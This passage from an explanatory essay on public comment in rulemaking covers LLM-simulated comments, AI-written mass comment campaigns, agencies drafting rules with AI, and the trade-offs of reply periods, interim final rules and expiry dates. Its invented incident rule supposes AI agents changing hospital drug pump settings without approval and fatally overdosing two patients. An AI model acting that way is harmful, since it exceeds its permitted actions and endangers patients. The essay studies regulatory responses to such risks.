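The models also wrote less about safety, which was the subject of about three quarters of the unions' claims but only 6 percent of the models'. Only 5 percent of gpt-5-mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of human claims. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads models to write more like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this.

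The best models available in late 2026 would probably score higher than these five, which are all older. But when the researchers gave gpt-5 facts from comments on other rules, its match rate rose from 18 to 25 percent, more than any assigned role achieved. The models seem to have lacked information more than instructions. Even a better model can't supply the number of the platform's audiobooks that use synthetic voices unless the platform has shared it. And even with a perfect simulation, the platform would get no warning of the audio clause and no chance to object.

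### Mass and machine-written comments

In DOCKETBench, the models imitated the style of public comments much better than their content. A machine-written comment can therefore look like testimony from someone with experience, which makes it harder for officials to tell which comments deserve careful reading.

It is unclear how common such letters are. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a check of 144 comments in two telecoms proceedings. Detection software classified 131 as entirely human-written and two as entirely AI-written. The institute discloses that Claude wrote the post. Both proceedings were technical and drew mainly companies and organized groups, so they are weak evidence about mass campaigns. A similar check of comments on federal student aid flagged about 30 percent as probably AI-written. Detectors miss some AI-written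 text and flag some human writing, so neither figure is exact.

The largest recent case concerns a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The air quality board rejected the plan 7 to 5, Canary Media reported. CiviClick denies sending emails without people's consent or using AI to fabricate them. The agency contacted some of the commenters to check, but too few replied for it to reach a firm conclusion.

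Consult's timings give a rough estimate of the work such a campaign creates for an agency. At 23 seconds each, checking the tags on 20,000 comments would take one person about 128 hours, or more than three weeks of work. The true figure would probably be higher, since the Scottish responses were mostly short answers to set questions. Checking whether the senders are real also takes time. A campaign can resend its letters in the second round with almost no effort, but the agency has to process them again.

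Grouping similar comments avoids much of the work of reading them. The program that Spangher and colleagues used compares short overlapping pieces of text and groups letters that share most of these pieces, so an official can read one copy instead of thousands. This works well on traditional form letters. It works less well if a language model has worded every letter differently, and the agency then needs software that groups comments by meaning.

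Either method can hide a new point. If a thousand people send the same letter and one adds a paragraph about a hearing aid that cannot play the spoken label properly, an agency that reads only a typical copy will miss that paragraph. Grouping by meaning is riskier because it may put the audiobook platform's comment with those from every other company that thinks labels are too expensive, even if the platform's reason is new.

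Filtering by length has the same drawback. Tran and colleagues left out comments shorter than two pages because earlier research suggested they seldom contain much substance. That is reasonable for a study of cited evidence, but an agency that did the same could miss a one-page letter containing the only available estimate of what it costs to label an audiobook catalogue.

### When agencies draft faster than people read

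Agencies have also begun to write rules with AI. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule.

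Some of these claims may be salesmanship. One attendee at a demonstration in December 2025 recalled that Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Staff also worried about errors in safety rules. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America thought the plan was especially problematic because so many experts had left the government. The department alone had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

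Outsiders can't easily tell which rules AI helped to write. The law professor Bridget Dooling notes in an abstract (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can escape detection. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) uses statistical methods to estimate how much AI-written text government documents contain. Such estimates can reveal a trend, but a company that wants to challenge a rule needs to know how the agency wrote that rule.

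Faster drafting also makes late changes easier for the agency, but it doesn't reduce the work of reading them. Officials could rewrite the labeling rule several times in an afternoon, and each version might affect different companies.

An agency that drafts a rule three months faster could instead use some of that time to hold a thirty-day second round of public comment, and still finish early. But Zerzan seemed more interested in producing more rules, telling colleagues, "We're flooding the zone." If agencies did that, the audiobook platform's lawyer would have more drafts to read in the same thirty days.

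## Which safeguards suit which late change, and at what cost?

An agency can handle a late change by printing alternatives in its first draft, holding a thirty-day second round of comment, explaining the change without reopening comment, or adopting the rule at once and taking comments afterwards. These options differ mainly in how long they take and who bears the risk if the agency has made a mistake.

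Take an invented rule on AI incidents. The draft requires companies that develop AI systems to report any "serious incident" to a regulator within ten days. After the comment period closes, the regulator makes three changes:

- It defines a serious incident as one that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or destroys at least $1 million of property, because many companies had asked what "serious" meant.
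- It extends the duty to hosting companies, which run other firms' models on their own servers, because it has learned that they often notice a failure first.
- It bans AI agents from changing the settings of hospital drug pumps without a nurse's approval, because agents have just given two patients fatal overdoses.

### Preventing the surprise

The regulator could have put some of this in the draft, as Colorado did with its two definitions. For example, it could have printed a $1 million threshold beside a $100,000 one and asked whether hosting companies should report too. This takes no extra time after the comment period, but readers have to work out the effects of versions that the regulator will never adopt. Five yes-or-no alternatives make 32 possible rules. An agency may also list options it isn't seriously considering, just to protect itself in court. No list would have included the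 pump ban, because the overdoses had not happened yet.

Reply comments help when someone else's comment persuades the agency to change a rule. After posting all the comments, the agency opens a second, shorter window in which people respond to one another. The Federal Communications Commission does this routinely. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure, recommends reply periods "where appropriate" in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2011). With a reply period, a patients' group could have answered the companies that wanted a high threshold in the incident rule.

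A reply period adds perhaps two weeks to every rule that has one, including rules the agency never changes. It also gives well-advised commenters a reason to hold back their best evidence until the reply window, when opponents can no longer answer it. An agency can refuse to consider new evidence in replies, but then it may have to ignore accurate evidence. Because replies come in before the agency decides on the final rule, they can't address changes that officials then come up with themselves.

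### Explaining or reopening the text

In 1976, ACUS recommended a second comment period when the comments or the agency's responses raise "new and important issues or serious conflicts of data". In 2011, it added that an agency should consider a supplemental notice when circumstances have materially changed. It also advised comment periods of at least 60 days for significant rules and 30 days for others, with an explanation for any shorter period.

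Limiting the second round to the changed provisions, as South Korea does, saves time but lets the regulator decide what counts as changed. The new definition of a serious incident alters the meaning of every clause that uses the phrase, even where the clause's wording stays the same. For example, a company may need longer than the ten-day deadline to find out whether damage exceeds $1 million. If the regulator takes comments only on the definition, companies can't object that the deadline may now be too short. The regulator should accept comments on any provision whose effect has changed.

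A change log takes much less work, since the officials who made the changes already know why. But it is difficult to get them to record their reasons candidly, and an entry such as "revised for clarity" can cover almost any change. The 1993 executive order on White House review requires agencies to identify the substantive changes made during that review, and which of them the White House suggested. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that agencies generally met this requirement but were uneven in attributing changes and disagreed about which ones were substantive.

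If the regulator publishes its log with the final rule, readers learn the reasons for changes but get no advance warning. Publishing it two weeks earlier would at least let a hosting company report an obvious error. The delay would stay short because officials wouldn't have to respond formally, but they could also ignore the company.

US agencies can make minor changes through direct final rulemaking, in which a rule takes effect automatically unless someone objects with a good reason. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends allowing at least 30 days for objections. An objection counts if it explains why the rule is inappropriate or would not work without a change. The procedure suits uncontroversial corrections but is poorly suited to contested definitions, because a single well-argued objection can force the agency to withdraw the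 rule.

### Adopting first and asking later

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency takes comments on it. Agencies usually justify this with the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies when prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". As ACUS summarizes the case law, comment is impracticable if it would keep the agency from doing its job on time, and unnecessary if the rule is trivial or the agency has no choice about its content. Comment is contrary to the public interest only in rare cases, when the procedure itself does harm. For instance, if an agency announced an export ban two months ahead, buyers would rush to stock up.

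Courts read the exception narrowly and have called it "essentially an emergency procedure," according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026). Agencies still rely on it frequently (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

ACUS wants agencies to take comments for at least 30 days after an interim final rule, and in most cases 60. Agencies should then issue a new final rule that confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one, and respond in it to every significant comment. In *Comment from Senior Fellow Michael E. Herz on Public Engagement*, Herz (2024) objected to a draft of this advice. He thought the extra work "just not worth it" for trivial rules or ones that soon expire, such as a season's catch limits for one fishery. His objection seems right for catch limits, but it would be a poor argument for a temporary AI rule that the agency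 can renew.

Agencies request comments on interim final rules far more often than they follow those rules with a final rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first proposing them. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them. They requested comments on 115 and received some on 109, but never issued a final rule for 64 of the 116 (55 percent).

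This overstates the neglect, because 30 of the 116 rules set up a pandemic loan program for small businesses that soon ended. But even if all 30 went unfinished, agencies also failed to finish 34 of the other 86, or about 40 percent. When they did issue a final rule, they nearly always documented how they had considered the comments (49 of 52 cases). Comment after adoption therefore seems to work as a real procedure only when the agency completes it.

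### What happens to an agency that skips comment wrongly?

In October 2017, three US departments issued interim final rules that let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraceptives out of their staff's health insurance. The departments then took comments and issued nearly identical final rules a year later. Pennsylvania and New Jersey sued, arguing that the comments had come too late and that the departments had never considered them with an open mind.

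The Supreme Court ruled for the departments in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). The interim rules contained everything that section 553 requires in a notice, people had a chance to comment, and the departments published the final rules, with reasons, at least 30 days before they took effect. The justices refused to add a test of "open-mindedness" that is not in the statute. They did not decide whether the departments had good cause to issue the interim rules without taking comments first.

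A later appeals court ruling makes that omission more important. In July 2025 the EPA issued an interim rule, without prior comment, that postponed pollution deadlines for steel plants. Environmental groups challenged it within weeks, but the EPA took comments and issued a final version in December. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule. As Hart-Curran and Kranz report, the judges wrote that even if the EPA had lacked good cause, they "could provide no meaningful relief".

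An agency that skips comment without a valid reason therefore risks fairly little, as long as it completes the rule before the court decides the case. Plants had five months of relief from the old deadlines, and no court will decide whether the EPA was entitled to grant it without taking comment first. The ruling's one benefit is that it gives agencies a reason to complete interim rules, which they often fail to do. Challengers can still win if they act quickly. In 2026 a trial court struck down much of an interim rule on immigration appeals within about three months, though that decision depended on exceptions other than good cause.

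An agency can also use the good cause exception to repeal a rule without comment. In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, the White House (2025) directed agency heads to "finalize rules without notice and comment" when repealing facially unlawful regulations, where the exception allows it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Repeal of Regulations That Are Unlawful* (2025), agencies were to judge their regulations against ten recent Supreme Court decisions. The memorandum's two reasons for skipping comment are that enforcing an unlawful regulation is against the public interest and that comment is unnecessary when the law requires repeal.

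The second reason is sound if a court has struck down that very regulation. But most of the ten decisions state general principles, and an agency has to work out what they mean for its own rules. Jones and Sarinsky (2025) point out in *Preventing Public Participation* that comments can help with this kind of legal question. An agency might also find that only part of a regulation is unlawful. And in *Ohio v. EPA*, one of the ten decisions, the Court faulted the EPA for failing to answer a comment.

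Few agencies had acted on this theory by August 2026, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz. They also cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31 percent of final rules in the administration's first six months. That share isn't obviously unusual, since GAO found in 2012 that agencies had issued 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of others without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. But the justification is new, and it could let any administration remove an AI rule it considers unlawful before anyone can argue that the rule is lawful.

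### The AI chip export rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule. It required licenses to export the weights (learned parameters) of the most advanced AI models, and to export advanced AI chips to much of the world. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS did not need good cause to skip prior comment, but it still chose to invite comments.

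The schedule made those comments less useful. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), the rule took effect on January 13, and the comment deadline and main compliance date were both May 15, so a company that used the full comment period would have had to comply the same day it submitted its comments.

The danger of stockpiling is a weak excuse for skipping a proposal, since buyers already had four months to stock up before they needed to comply. BIS could have published a proposal in January, taken comments for 60 days and still started enforcement in May. A more likely reason for the hurry is that a new president was about to take office, and a proposal would have left the decision to his officials.

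The new officials dropped the rule anyway. On May 13, two days before the comment deadline, BIS told companies in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind and replace it later. A year after the announcement, the rule was still in the regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

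Exporters spent that time guessing at the replacement. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The next version came on November 19 as another interim final rule, effective the day it was published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new license requirements for data centers that sell significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, and for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The law firm had expected some of the changes but not others. Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that Commerce formally repealed the 2025 rule at the same time.

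The public had three days to read the November rule before it applied. It is also unclear who should answer for the rule, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted it.

For 22 months, the government had an interim rule that it neither enforced nor finished. Taking comments first might not have saved the rule, since the new administration rejected its whole approach. But adopting it quickly did not make it last, and companies paid lawyers to study requirements that never applied.

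### Should urgent rules expire?

An expiry date discourages an agency from leaving an interim rule unfinished, because the rule lapses if the agency does not answer the comments in time. This works only if the agency wants to keep the rule, and it gives opponents a reason to stall. Companies may also be slow to spend money complying with a rule that might lapse in a year. A review date instead favors keeping the rule, which continues if officials miss the date or renew it without much thought.

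A temporary rule can end before its permanent replacement is ready, as happened in US workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard immediately if workers face grave danger, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. In June 2021, OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from COVID-19. It withdrew nearly all of that standard in December, as a new wave of infections was building, because it could not finish the permanent one in time. Six months was unrealistic, since OSHA's ordinary standards took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office.

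An expiry date should depend on how long the agency needs to read comments and decide. A year may be reasonable for a narrow ban but much too short for a rule covering a whole industry.

### How much does procedure slow agencies down?

OSHA's seven years seem to confirm a complaint American legal scholars have made since around 1990, that hearings, cost studies, White House review and lawsuits have "ossified" rulemaking. They argue that agencies regulate slowly or stop trying as a result. According to Seidenfeld (2024), following ordinary procedure delays a rule's benefits, but skipping it makes the rule less likely to serve the public.

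Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee twice tested the ossification claim, which holds that more procedural requirements lead agencies to issue fewer rules or take much longer to issue them. Their 2010 study used thousands of federal rules from the 1980s to the 2000s, and their 2012 study covered the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990. They found only weak and mixed evidence of either effect, and agencies issued most rules reasonably fast.

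Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that they had studied the wrong agency. Most rules are minor and uncontested, so average completion times will look short even if a few expensive, contested rules take a decade. Interior issued few rules of that kind. Pierce has a point, and a rule on AI incidents would probably be contested. But his reply doesn't establish how large the effect is. OSHA, the usual example of a slow agency, also has to meet requirements that most agencies don't, including holding public hearings on request. Neither side can easily count the rules that agencies never started.

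This research also covers the whole burden of procedure, not just the effect of one more month of comment. Thirty days is about 1 percent of a seven-year process, but 8 percent of a twelve-month one. The agency also needs time to read and answer the new comments, which can take longer than the comment period. An extra round is a small burden for an agency that is already slow, but a heavy one for an agency with a short deadline from the legislature, as is usual with AI.

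### When another round does harm

Critics of extra rounds can accept all this and still object that the burden falls on the wrong people. Patients bear the risk while the regulator takes comments on the pump ban. Patients are unlikely to write in, but the makers of the pumps and the agents certainly will, and they can use the second round to ask for more, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did in Colorado. Officials who expect this may leave a mediocre draft alone, in which case a safeguard meant for outsiders would have given insiders another chance to comment and left the public with a worse rule.

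This argument is serious, and it is strongest for late changes that add protection against an immediate danger. When a change removes protection, the same reasoning favors taking comment. Skipping comment when the EPA postponed the steel plants' deadlines helped the plants, while delaying the postponement to take comment would have helped people living nearby. The worry about officials' incentives applies mainly to long second rounds, since few officials would abandon a good idea to avoid two weeks of comment on one clause.

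### Choosing for the incident rule

A different safeguard suits each of the regulator's three changes, depending on whether people could foresee the change, what new burden it brings and what would be lost by waiting.

| Late change | Foreseeable? | New burden | Cost of waiting | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "serious incident" | Yes | Little | Would hold up the whole rule | Change log with reasons |
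| Hosting companies | No | Large for those firms | Some missed reports | 30-day round on that part only |
| Ban on unsupervised pump changes | No | Large for some hospitals | Possibly lives | Interim final rule, 60 days of comment, expiry after a year |

Anyone who read the draft could see that the regulator might define "serious incident", and companies had asked it to. A log should explain why the regulator chose $1 million, but a patients' group could reasonably want more. Under the new definition, a system that wrongly denies a thousand people their medication need not be reported unless someone ends up in hospital, so patients may see a large exemption where companies see a clarification. If the draft had suggested that such cases would count, the group would have a good claim to a short second round of comment.

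The hosting companies had no reason to read a draft about developers, so the regulator should adopt the developers' duties now and take comments on the hosts' duties in a second round. Whether that round is worth the wait depends on guesses that the regulator can at least state openly. Suppose 300 hosting companies would each spend $20,000 on a reporting system, and there is a one in five chance that commenters identify a way to avoid that expense, perhaps by passing existing logs to the developer. The second round then saves $1.2 million on average (300 × $20,000 × 0.2). If it takes two months, and hosts would have reported four incidents a month that developers missed, the regulator loses eight reports. The round is worthwhile unless each report is worth more than $150,000.

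Someone who thinks one of those eight reports could expose a fault before it kills a patient will value them far more highly and prefer to adopt the hosts' duties immediately as an interim rule. Under US law, the regulator would have trouble showing good cause for this, because it faces no emergency involving hosts. A compromise is to ask hosts to report voluntarily during the two months.

For the pump ban, even a thirty-day wait is hard to defend after two deaths. The regulator should issue the ban as a separate interim rule, so that a lawsuit over pumps cannot hold up the reporting duties. It should still telephone some hospitals first, since ACUS advises consulting informally before invoking good cause. A ward that relies on agents at night may have one nurse for thirty patients, so a ban that starts at midnight could cause missed doses. After two days of calls, the regulator might decide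 to allow a week for rearranging shifts.

People who agree on all of that could still disagree about the expiry date. A hospital manager who knows that agencies leave many interim rules unfinished would want the ban to lapse after a year unless the regulator answers the comments. The families of the two patients would point to OSHA's withdrawn standard and object that the pumps would become dangerous again because the regulator missed a deadline.
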